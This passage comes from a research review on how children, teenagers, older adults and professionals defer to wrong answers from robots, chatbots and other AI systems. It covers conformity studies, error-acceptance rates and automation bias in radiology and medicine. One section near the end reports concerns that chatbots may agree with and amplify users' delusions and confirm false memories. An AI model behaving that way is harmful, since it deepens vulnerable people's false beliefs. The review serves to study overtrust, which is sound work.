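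Novelty could explain that preference, since a talking robot is exciting to a child who has never met one. Dolan mentions this possibility and calls for longer studies, which could test whether the preference fades as the robot becomes familiar. Novelty is a poor explanation for the Xiaomi speaker results, though, because adults favored the speaker more than children did and were presumably less excited by it. The adults probably favored it because they expected it to have the answers.

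Children's familiarity with talking devices may also have changed since some of these experiments. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018. Li and colleagues cite surveys showing that the share of American children up to age eight with a smart speaker at home rose from 9% in 2017 to 41% in 2020. Children who use such devices every day may find them less exciting, but they may also have learned that the answers are usually right, which would make them slower to stop trusting a machine after a few errors.

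Young children may also forgive people because they think the mistakes are deliberate. In Stower's experiment, children tended to think that the unreliable human had done things on purpose, but they did not think this of the unreliable robot. An adult who deliberately calls a ball a chair may be joking and probably knows the right word, whereas a robot that does so by accident may not know it. A child who reasoned this way would keep listening to the person because the mistakes revealed little about what the person knew. To test this, researchers could give each child one informant and vary whether its mistakes looked like jokes or slips.

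The evidence best supports a mixed account in which children use a machine's track record from about age three, give people extra leeway for another year or two, and are influenced by a robot's appeal when the track record doesn't settle the question. The claim about leeway rests on two single-informant experiments with 300 children in total, and the claim about appeal rests mainly on one online experiment.

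### Mistakes that a child cannot catch

Differences between the tasks may explain why preschoolers seem more discerning than the university students in Jones and colleagues' experiments, who without feedback followed an always-wrong AI as readily as an always-right one. The students were deciding whether to change their answer to a hard question, not whether to accept a new word as the children were. The children had also just watched the machine make a mistake they could recognize without feedback, since even three-year-olds know that a ball isn't a chair.

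In the experiments by Geiskkovitch, Stower and Li Zhe's team, the unreliable informant also had an unusually clear record. It was wrong about every familiar object, and the test followed in the same session. These results don't show how children judge a machine that is right nine times out of ten, or whether they remember its mistakes the next day.

At home, a child is more likely to ask a smart speaker about something she doesn't know. If it gives her a wrong answer about what a shark eats, she can't tell, and she won't trust the speaker less unless someone corrects the mistake.

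## Do schoolchildren and teenagers defer more than adults?

In one experiment, schoolchildren went along with robots' wrong answers and adults did not. In another, six- and seven-year-olds gave up on an unreliable partner more readily than adults did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first experiment tested group pressure and the second tested trust in a single partner. Studies of chatbots show that schoolchildren and teenagers often miss errors, but they don't show whether adults would miss fewer.

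### Three robots at a table

Vollmer's team replaced the human confederates in Asch's line-matching task with three Nao robots. The robots sat around a table with the participant, looked at lines on a television screen and answered aloud before the participant did. In 12 rounds, as in Asch's experiment, they all gave the same wrong answer. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half, which the researchers intended as mild social pressure.

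Of the 60 adults who took part, 20 worked alone, 20 sat with three human confederates and 20 sat with the robots. The human confederates made adults clearly less accurate in the 12 critical rounds. The robots had no detectable effect, as in an earlier experiment with four Nao robots. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a slight effect of the robots, but not one as large as that of the human confederates. Vollmer and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people.

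The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. In the critical rounds, children with the robots were less accurate than children working alone, and 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer. The children with robots did no worse in the six neutral rounds, so they were not just distracted by the novelty of sitting with robots.

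That 74% is a share of errors, not a follow rate. The researchers compared it with the 50% they would expect if children's errors fell evenly on the two wrong lines, and the test statistic they report corresponds to 48 matching errors out of 65. The 22 children had 264 critical rounds between them, so the follow rate over all critical rounds was

48 / (22 × 12) ≈ 0.18

The children gave the robots' wrong answer in fewer than one in five of the rounds where the robots were wrong, and answered about three quarters of those rounds correctly. Adults with human confederates gave the same wrong answer as the confederates in 29 of the 240 rounds where the confederates were wrong, or 12%.

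Some of the matching errors were probably coincidences. Seventeen errors differed from the robots' answer. If the errors that the robots did not cause were split evenly between the two wrong lines, about 17 others matched the robots' answer by chance. The robots would then have caused the remaining 31 matching errors, which occurred in 12% of the critical rounds.

The experiment didn't test children alongside human peers, so it can't show that the effect on children is specific to robots. Such a test is difficult because several children would have to pose convincingly as fellow participants. Seven-year-olds may go along more with any group, although Vollmer and colleagues cite mixed findings on age and conformity.

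The children and adults also took part under different conditions. The adults were paid volunteers in a university laboratory and were told on an information sheet that the study compared how humans and robots see. The children were at school, where an adult told them they were doing an "eye test". The experimenter called the robots by name and made eye contact with each of them, which may have given the robots some of the adult's authority. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that robots outside the laboratory usually belong to someone too, and so may carry their owner's influence.

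### A partner that starts getting things wrong

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a direct comparison of children and adults. In the study, 168 American children aged four to seven and 168 adults played an online word-guessing game. In each of eight rounds, the participant saw an unfamiliar object and three invented names for it. A partner, either a Nao robot or a young woman on prerecorded video, suggested one of the names, and the participant then chose. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four, and participants saw the result after every round.

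The partner reacted to its own errors in one of three ways. One version said "oops I made a mistake", another added "I am so sorry", and a third pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". With two kinds of partner and three reactions, there were six groups of 28 children and six of 28 adults.

The table shows how often people chose the name their partner suggested. The ranges cover the two kinds of partner in the first round and the six groups in later rounds.

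| Round | Partner's errors so far | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No record yet | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Adults followed an unknown partner more readily than children did, and most of them forgave its first error. Between the first five rounds and the last three, the share of rounds in which people followed the partner fell by 33 percentage points among adults and 45 among six- and seven-year-olds, even though adults started from a higher share.

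By the last round, however, the adults may no longer have trusted the partner. None of the six adult groups matched its suggestion at a rate reliably different from one third, the rate expected from ignoring the partner and picking a name at random. Some children went further and avoided the partner's suggestion, which was the better strategy because the game counted either of the other two names as correct in the last four rounds.

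Flanagan and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern in which preschoolers and adults trust an inaccurate partner more than six- and seven-year-olds do. The evidence is weaker for the preschoolers. They followed wrong suggestions more often than the six- and seven-year-olds did, but they also followed right ones more often, and their drop in trust did not differ reliably from that of the six- and seven-year-olds or the adults.

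Children and adults lost trust in the woman at much the same rate as in the robot. The six- and seven-year-olds seem to have been warier of any unreliable partner, human or robot. Children who thought the robot knew the answers to many questions trusted it more. Children's trust in the robot was not linked to whether they thought it had a mind of its own, unlike in Brink and Wellman's study of three-year-olds.

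### Apologies and bad intentions

Children took the partner's stated intentions into account. By the seventh round, they were much less likely to follow a partner that admitted to misleading them than one that admitted a mistake, with or without an apology. Only 7% followed the woman who had twice laughed about giving a wrong answer, compared with the one-third expected from guessing.

Adults also recognized the bad intent when the researchers asked about it afterward, but the intent did not reliably change how often they followed the partner. In the seventh round, 54% still chose the name suggested by the woman who had laughed. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults are used to people and machines being sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a few errors don't convince them that the next answer will be wrong too. That would make sense after an honest mistake, but it is a poor reason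 to follow someone who has just said she is giving wrong answers.

Apologies mainly affected the older children, and only when they came from the robot. Six- and seven-year-olds had about 3.3 times the odds of following an apologetic robot as an apologetic woman. This estimate is very uncertain (plausible range 1.1 to 10) because each comparison involved only about 14 older children per group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that these children heard the woman's apology as ordinary manners but took the robot's as sincere because they did not expect a machine to apologize. The robot went on to give more wrong answers, so the children who kept following it lost more rounds.

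The difference between children and adults may be partly due to how they played. An experimenter on a video call told each child after every round whether the partner had been right. Adults read the same feedback on their own screens with nobody watching, and may have cared less about the names of imaginary objects. Flanagan and colleagues also think first-graders may have taken a word game more seriously because they are getting used to having their reading assessed. These results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance.

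### Saying an answer and believing it

Age alone is unlikely to explain why the two experiments had different results. Children in the word game became less trusting between the ages of four and seven. If that trend continued, seven- to nine-year-olds should have been good at resisting Vollmer's robots.

The two tasks put different kinds of pressure on a child. In the line task, the child could see the right answer but had to contradict three robots aloud, in front of them and an adult. A child who gave in may never have believed the robots. In the word game, the child had no evidence of the object's name except the partner's suggestion, and rejecting it meant contradicting only one recorded partner.

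The tasks also differed in feedback. Players in the word game learned four times that their partner was wrong, much like Jones's students who received feedback, but nobody told the children in the line task that the robots were wrong. The children could see the errors for themselves, but three confident robots might make a seven-year-old wonder whether she had misunderstood the "eye test".

A child could therefore distrust a robot's answers and still repeat them under group pressure. Private answers would have helped show whether this happened, but the children in Vollmer's study answered aloud.

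Asking a chatbot for help with homework is closer to the word game, because there is one source and no group to contradict. But the student usually gets no feedback.

### Errors that look like good answers

In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 middle-school girls at two technology workshops screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong. The girls marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. They marked the wrong answers as correct 59% of the time.

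The girls most often accepted the wrong instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs (73%), because they found the numbered steps convincing. A list of research papers on machine learning fooled 55%, partly because it gave dates and plausible titles. A wrong answer to 32,874 multiplied by 34,918 was accepted by 51%, and several girls reasoned that a computer must be able to do what a calculator does. Solyst and colleagues list ChatGPT's answer as 1,147,010, but the true product is more than a billion, and rounding both numbers down to 30,000 would have exposed the error.

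In one workshop, a few girls noticed something odd in the working and did the multiplication themselves, and others then copied them. Only 36% of the 14 girls in that group accepted the answer, compared with 67% of the 12 at the other workshop, where few girls checked. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that classmates can push a child toward the right answer, as Vollmer's robots pushed children toward a wrong one.

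The 59% is closer to a follow rate than any survey result is, but the girls were judging someone else's screenshots and risked nothing by being wrong. Only ten of them had heard of ChatGPT before. Solyst and colleagues don't report a comparable acceptance rate for the two correct answers, so the girls may have been able to tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. No adults judged the same screenshots.

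High school students also accept errors when they use a chatbot for their own work. In a randomized trial of math practice at a high school in Turkey, some students could use a standard version of GPT-4. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4 solved the problems correctly about half the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and made arithmetic errors in 8%. The researchers had not planted these errors. PsyPost reports that students copied the flawed answers onto their practice sheets and were then unprepared to solve similar problems alone.

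This is probably the most realistic evidence of teenagers deferring to wrong answers, but it doesn't give a rate that could be compared with adults'. The students may also have copied answers without believing them. Most simply asked for the answer, and a student who wants to finish a worksheet may not care whether it's right.

### Explanations that explain little

An answer can also mislead a student into thinking she understands something. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French students aged 14 and 15 used ChatGPT 3.5 to investigate six science problems. For each problem, the researchers supplied either a precise or a vague question that the students could ask. The students could also write their own and ask as many as they liked.

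Students had to rate every reply from 1 to 3. The researchers separately classified each reply as high-level if it explained a mechanism or supported an inference, or low-level if it was vague, circular or isolated. Students gave a 2 or a 3 to 75.9% of the high-level replies and 71.4% of the low-level ones.

The researchers summarized how well each student told the two apart with a measure called d-prime:

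d′ = z(share of good replies accepted) − z(share of poor replies accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. A student who accepts good and poor replies equally often scores 0, and a higher score means the student is better at telling them apart. The average score was 0.07, indistinguishable from chance.

The students may have been more perceptive than this suggests. A rating of 2 meant that the reply was general or incomplete and did not fully help the student understand the task, which fairly describes a low-level reply. Counting a 2 as acceptance therefore treats some accurate judgments as mistakes. The percentage of low-level replies rated 3 would better measure how often students were fooled.

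Only 14 of the 63 students asked ChatGPT any follow-up questions. Even when they correctly judged a reply to be unsatisfactory, they followed it up only 31.8% of the time. On average, they explained about half of the six problems correctly, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve all six. Students who felt more confident about a topic beforehand were worse at judging the replies, as were those with more positive attitudes toward AI.

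Abdelghani and colleagues studied weak explanations rather than planted falsehoods, so the 71.4% can't be compared with the rates at which people followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot. People in both studies accepted good and bad output at fairly similar rates, but the teenagers rated explanations while the adults chose answers, so the results don't show which group was better at telling good output from bad.

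Younger children can have the same difficulty even when they can compare two explanations. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, told 143 children aged four to six what a voice assistant and another child had supposedly said about questions such as how fish breathe. One gave a real explanation and the other a circular one. On the first question, most children sided with the assistant, and the type of explanation it gave made no detectable difference.

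### What young people say about AI

Many studies measure children's opinions of AI without testing whether they accept its errors. In *Almighty ChatGPT?*, Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 870 gifted students in grades 6 to 8. The share who believed that generative AI knows everything was 20% in 2023 and 16% in 2024. Students surveyed in both years did not change their views on average, so the fall seems to reflect differences between successive groups of students. More intelligent students were less likely to hold the belief, so it may be more common in ordinary classrooms.

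In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), 8 of 37 children aged six to ten said that an AI called SmartBot always gives correct information. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review, found that school-age children and teenagers understood from disclaimers that chatbots have limits, but the youngest children did not.

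Most schoolchildren know that AI can be wrong, yet Solyst's students called most of the wrong answers correct. These findings are compatible because people can believe that a chatbot makes mistakes and still fail to notice a particular one.

Children may also mean something different from researchers when they call a chatbot trustworthy. In workshops described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 elementary, middle and high school students built their own chatbots. Middle school students built 34 chatbots for hobbies and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student built two chatbots, one about science and one that gave false answers, and called both trustworthy "because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". A student who defines the word that way could say in a survey that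 she trusts a chatbot even if she believes nothing it says.

The younger students also made their chatbots sound more certain. On a scale from 1 to 3, elementary and middle school students set confidence to about 2.6 or 2.7 on average, while high school students averaged 2.3 and made their chatbots more open about their limits. But the groups differed in setting as well as age, since the elementary students attended a summer school program, the middle school students a two-day camp and the high school students an online course. Ozturk and colleagues also had the system add plausible errors to replies when a chatbot's instructions were poor, but they report on the students' designs and reasoning, not how often the students believed those errors.

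Children's stated preferences depend on the subject too. Haber's participants preferred asking a voice assistant about science to asking either another child or a teacher. But in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a University of Michigan student project, children said they would rather ask a person than a chatbot about their health. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found that children began to prefer a robot with a "mind" for factual questions at about seven and a half.

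Surveys comparing teenagers with adults give conflicting results on who trusts technology more. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a finding that people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did. But it also lists studies in which younger adults trusted automation, self-driving cars and customer service chatbots less than older adults did.

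### Catching more errors with age

Children seem to get better at spotting errors as they grow up. In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard report early results from 149 of a planned 288 children aged 7 to 14. Each child read statements from two adults, two doctors or two chatbots and said which one had made an error. Younger children found the error less often. However, the errors were in grammar, so the results may not show how well children spot a chatbot's false answers, which are usually grammatical.

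*Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents judge online sources, found that older adolescents were more selective than younger ones about sources that had made errors of meaning. The age groups did not differ in their response to typing errors. The sources were not AI systems, but the result suggests that the ability to trust a source less after it makes a false statement is still developing in the teenage years.

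Children should defer less as they get older and better at detecting errors, but only on questions where they have some way of noticing the error. In the word game, this skill would not have helped anyone before the feedback arrived.

### The same wrong answers for children and adults

No published experiment appears to have given children and adults the same wrong answers from a chatbot and compared how often they accepted them. In the closest study, by Langer and colleagues, 37 children and 49 adults aged 18 to 34 judged whether a person or an AI had produced each of the same 128 short texts and pictures. Half were AI-generated. Adults were correct 59% of the time and children 49%, when guessing would give 50%.

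Children tended to think that a person had made AI-generated content, especially pictures of faces. This mistake could matter if children are warier of AI than of people, because they wouldn't apply that caution to a text they thought a teacher had written. But the children didn't have to judge whether the content was true, and a child who wrongly thinks a person wrote a paragraph about the moon could still judge every fact in it correctly.

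A proper comparison would have to account for adults knowing more. Suppose a child knows the answers to three of ten questions and an adult knows seven. Both reject the chatbot's answer when they know the right one and accept it otherwise. If the chatbot is wrong about all ten, the child follows it seven times and the adult three times, although they trust it equally. Flanagan's word game avoided this problem because neither children nor adults could know the invented names.

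Researchers could test whether children trust chatbots more than adults do by choosing questions on which each person is equally unsure, much as Jones and colleagues used their students' confidence to select questions. Giving everyone identical questions would instead show who ends up with more wrong answers, which a school would need to know when deciding whether to hand out a chatbot.

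## Which adults are more likely to accept wrong answers?

Adults are more likely to accept a wrong answer when they are unsure of their own. Beginners in a profession also accept more of an AI's mistakes than experienced colleagues do. Age predicts acceptance less reliably. Older people have relied too heavily on some kinds of faulty automation, but studies of newer AI systems have produced conflicting results. Few experiments with wrong answers have included adults who are in distress, have delusional beliefs or have cognitive disabilities.

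### What older adults say about AI

Trust in AI does not rise or fall steadily with age. For *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, researchers showed 1,485 American adults a system that supposedly answered questions. Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions, such as whether to take the drug Topamax while already taking Tylenol, and rated each answer. Those aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less trustworthy than average, and those aged 43 to 57 rated it as more trustworthy. People aged 58 to 77 rated its trustworthiness close to average but, like the youngest group, rated the individual answers as less accurate.

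Older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check an answer about health or medication against another source, and less likely to say so about cooking, travel or careers. If they did as they said, they would be better protected against errors about medication doses than errors about visa rules. But every answer in the experiment was accurate, so the ratings measure needless skepticism, not whether participants would have accepted a wrong answer.

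Of the earlier studies in the paper's table, two found more trust among younger people and five found less. The results differ partly because the studies defined age groups differently. A 35-year-old would count as older in the study of a customer service chatbot, which compared people aged 17 to 28 with people aged 29 to 39, but as younger in the study of self-driving cars, which put everyone from 18 to 51 in one group.

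*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* found no overall age difference in trust, although it is listed in the table as showing less trust among the young. Younger adults did lower their trust more than older adults when the car's technology failed. This is the most relevant result in the table because it suggests that older people are more forgiving of a system's failures. But participants only rated scenarios and never had to decide whether to rely on a car.

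### What older adults do with faulty systems

In older adults, trust in automation (an attitude) can differ from reliance on it (a behavior). *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* summarizes earlier experiments in which older adults depended too much on imperfect automation and performed worse than younger adults because of it. Yet in opinion surveys, older people were more negative about self-driving cars than younger people.

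One possible reason older adults rely too much on a system is that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, declines with age. This could make it harder to notice the system's errors, to remember them when judging its next answer, and to think of an alternative once the system has clearly failed. If so, older adults should do better when the screen displays the system's past errors, so that they don't have to keep count.

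*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found the opposite pattern in an experiment where people made a decision, saw an AI's advice and could then change their mind. The likelihood of relying on the advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age. If the trend is linear, a 65-year-old would be about 14 percentage points less likely to take the advice than a 25-year-old. This estimate is for advice in general, and someone who takes less advice of every kind avoids some errors but also misses some correct answers.

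*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT could change people's minds about two moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge. The participants were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83. They rated how appropriate the sacrifice was, received an argument from ChatGPT against their view, and then rated the sacrifice again.

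About 32% of participants switched sides on the first dilemma and 37% on the second. Older adults tended to switch more often, and on the first dilemma they moved significantly further toward ChatGPT's position. On the second, older adults with lower cognitive test scores were significantly more likely to end up on ChatGPT's side.

Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so the participants who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. Everyone received a counterargument, so some participants could have switched just because they thought about the question again. The study could also have missed a sizable age difference. The researchers calculated that if half of one group switched, they could reliably detect a difference only if about 78% of the other group did.

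The earlier automation experiments therefore remain the best evidence that older adults follow more errors, but it is unclear how far they apply to chatbots. When an alarm fails, its user has to work out what went wrong. A chatbot's wrong answer usually comes with an explanation, and an older person may know enough about the subject to spot the error. But a long, fluent explanation may be harder to remember while checking it. None of these studies compared how often older and younger adults follow a chatbot's wrong answers to factual questions.

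### Radiologists and false suggestions

Professional experience offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, which gave the system a good track record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

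| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists who rated an image wrongly may have chosen a category other than the suggested one, so the error rates are upper limits on how often they followed wrong suggestions. These limits are about 80% for inexperienced radiologists, 75% for moderately experienced ones and 55% for very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly each radiologist was biased when the suggested category was too high, an error that could lead to unnecessary tests in practice. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

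The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but has no results for readers who saw no suggestion, so some of the gap could come from correct suggestions helping readers and some from wrong ones misleading them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

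*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, tested nine readers on brain scans from 20 cases. They looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, in each case once with an AI's markings and once without. Some of the markings were false alarms. The table shows how often readers rated those cases as unremarkable, the lowest level of suspicion.

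| Readers | Without the AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without the AI, the least and most experienced readers cleared the same share of these cases. When the AI raised a false alarm, the most experienced readers cleared the same share as before, but their colleagues changed their ratings. Experience may therefore help people explain away a false alarm, for instance by recognizing a harmless variation in an artery, as well as help them know the answer in advance. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which implies about three readers per group, so one unusually stubborn expert could have changed the result a lot.

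An AI can also mislead professionals by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their misses were errors of omission, since the AI had given them no wrong finding to accept. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so again the figures do not describe routine screening.

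### Doctors and a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so they had training in AI's weaknesses as well as in medicine. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three of the six cases in one group, while the other group's advice contained no errors.

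According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training did not fully protect them, but it may have helped. The trial could not test this because it included no untrained doctors. As in the mammogram experiment, the trial compared good advice with bad, so the lower score reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the loss of useful ones.

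A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 physicians trained to use AI on similar cases with planted errors. Those who also saw ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice from AI. Sánchez reports a randomized trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A professional who generally resists AI advice will avoid some of its errors but also miss diagnoses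 that the AI gets right.

Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more knowledge were more accurate on the initial questions, but they were no harder to persuade. This does not contradict the radiology results, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The way the researchers selected questions also meant that even someone who knew a lot of physics had to discuss some they had confidently got wrong. That selection removed much of the advantage that knowledge would normally give.

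### Trust, intelligence and a taste for thinking

Even people with the same training differ in how readily they follow AI. After solving their puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants rated their trust in AI and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first study, those who consulted the chatbot were more likely to follow its wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on the test.

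The researchers report these links as odds ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in trust, roughly the step from an average person to someone who trusts AI more than 84% of people do, multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47. The same increase in fluid intelligence multiplied them by 0.23. For someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers (odds of four to one), one standard deviation more trust would raise the rate to about 93%, and one standard deviation more fluid intelligence would lower it to about 48%.

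These are correlations, because the researchers measured people's trust and intelligence but did not change them. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led some to report more trust in it. Attention could explain part of the link with intelligence, since a bored participant would probably do badly on a quick test and also copy more answers. More intelligent participants could also have rejected wrong answers simply because they had solved the puzzles, without being any warier of chatbots.

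In the second study, trust again predicted following the chatbot's answers, but fluid intelligence did not. But that analysis combined right and wrong answers. If more intelligent people follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often, the two tendencies could cancel out. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, people with higher intelligence scores were again better at resisting wrong answers. Regular users of the chatbot in the second study reported much more trust in AI than people who opened the chat once or never, but the two groups had almost identical intelligence scores.

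People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also seem less likely to accept wrong answers. When Jones and colleagues pooled their first three experiments, they found that the persuasion rate was about 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. This effect is small, and feedback on the advisor's track record made a far larger difference. Within single experiments, the scale that included this trait predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently. After a correction for testing ten traits at once, the link with the persuasion rate fell just short of statistical significance.

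In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the chatbot less often. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better than others at rejecting its wrong answers. They may prefer to solve puzzles themselves. That preference would protect them from a chatbot they have to choose to consult, but not from an AI summary that appears above their search results.

Trust in AI does not always predict whether people accept its answers. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who would switch sides. People also sometimes follow advisors they distrust. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet most still switched to its answer in the final round.

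People's confidence in a particular answer is a more consistent predictor than any of these traits. Less confident people were easier to persuade in all four of Jones's experiments and more likely to switch sides in Tamura's. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, each additional point of confidence on a 100-point scale made people 0.49 percentage points less likely to change their decision, so someone 40 points less confident would be about 20 percentage points more likely to change it. Confidence varies by question, so the same person may be easy to mislead about tax law but very hard to mislead about football.

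### Distress, delusions and disability

The evidence on people in distress, people with delusional beliefs and heavy users of companion chatbots comes mainly from case reports and surveys, not experiments with wrong answers. Case reports can show that someone's false belief grew stronger while they were talking to a chatbot, but not how often this happens. They also cannot show whether the chatbot was the cause, because a person who is becoming ill may start using a chatbot more. Surveys of heavy users have a similar weakness, since loneliness could be a reason people use companion chatbots as well as a result of using them.

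Shaw and Nave, citing Hudon and Stip (2025), warn that conversational AI may amplify delusional beliefs in vulnerable users, a risk known as "AI psychosis". They did not test this, and the usual measures of deference would not test it well. In most experiments the AI supplies the wrong answer, whereas a person with a delusion already holds the false belief and the danger is that the chatbot will agree with it. A persuasion rate counts only cases where the user and the AI disagree, so it would leave these cases out.

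Researchers could instead measure whether agreement makes people more certain. In the opening rounds of Jones's third experiment, students whose advisor argued for the answer they already had became about 8 points less confident on average, perhaps because they were already so sure that their confidence had little room to rise. This doesn't show that agreeing with delusions is harmless, because delusions matter far more to the people who hold them than a physics question does. The false-memory experiment by Chan and colleagues is somewhat closer to the case of delusions, because their chatbot confirmed false details that witnesses had accepted, but the witnesses had no false belief of their own before the experiment.

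Jones and colleagues suggest that emotional attachment to an AI system could make people easier to influence. Five short conversations with an unfamiliar advisor cannot test this. A better experiment would give regular users of a companion chatbot the same wrong answer, either from their own companion or from an unfamiliar assistant. If attachment matters, they should accept the answer more often from their companion, especially if they have used the chatbot for a long time.

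There is also little evidence about people with cognitive or learning disabilities. Tamura's finding about older adults with lower cognitive scores cannot be assumed to apply to people with dementia or an intellectual disability, because none of the participants reported a history of dementia and their IQ scores ranged from 79 to 154. An experiment with these groups would need to distinguish deference to an AI from a general tendency to agree with suggestions, for example by having a person give some of the wrong answers.

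Researchers cannot ethically give false medical advice to someone in a crisis, but they could use harmless questions instead, as developmental psychologists already do with preschoolers.

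## Does authority make people accept wrong answers?

A machine can have authority because people think it is an expert, because it is in charge of them, or because an organization backs it. In some experiments, people accepted a wrong answer slightly more readily when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but in others the supposed source made no difference. Robots in charge can get many people to continue a task they want to stop, but in one experiment, a robot that ran the session was less persuasive about answers than one that assisted. Researchers have hardly tested whether a company's or hospital's backing makes people accept a chatbot's errors.

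### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about trust in machine expertise seem to contradict each other. People tend to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm (algorithm aversion), but they also tend to give the same advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than from people (algorithm appreciation).

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how past students had ranked among their classmates. The researchers told everyone that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model. Some participants then made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results, some saw the model's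 predictions and the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Finally, everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it missed by about 23 percentile points on average and participants missed by about 27. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and when the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, where people's error was almost twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model every time, while seeing a human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one study.

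In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the estimate, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the other. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would have moved to about 150 with the algorithm label and 147 with the other. Logg and her coauthors found the same preference when people predicted the popularity of songs and romantic attraction between strangers.

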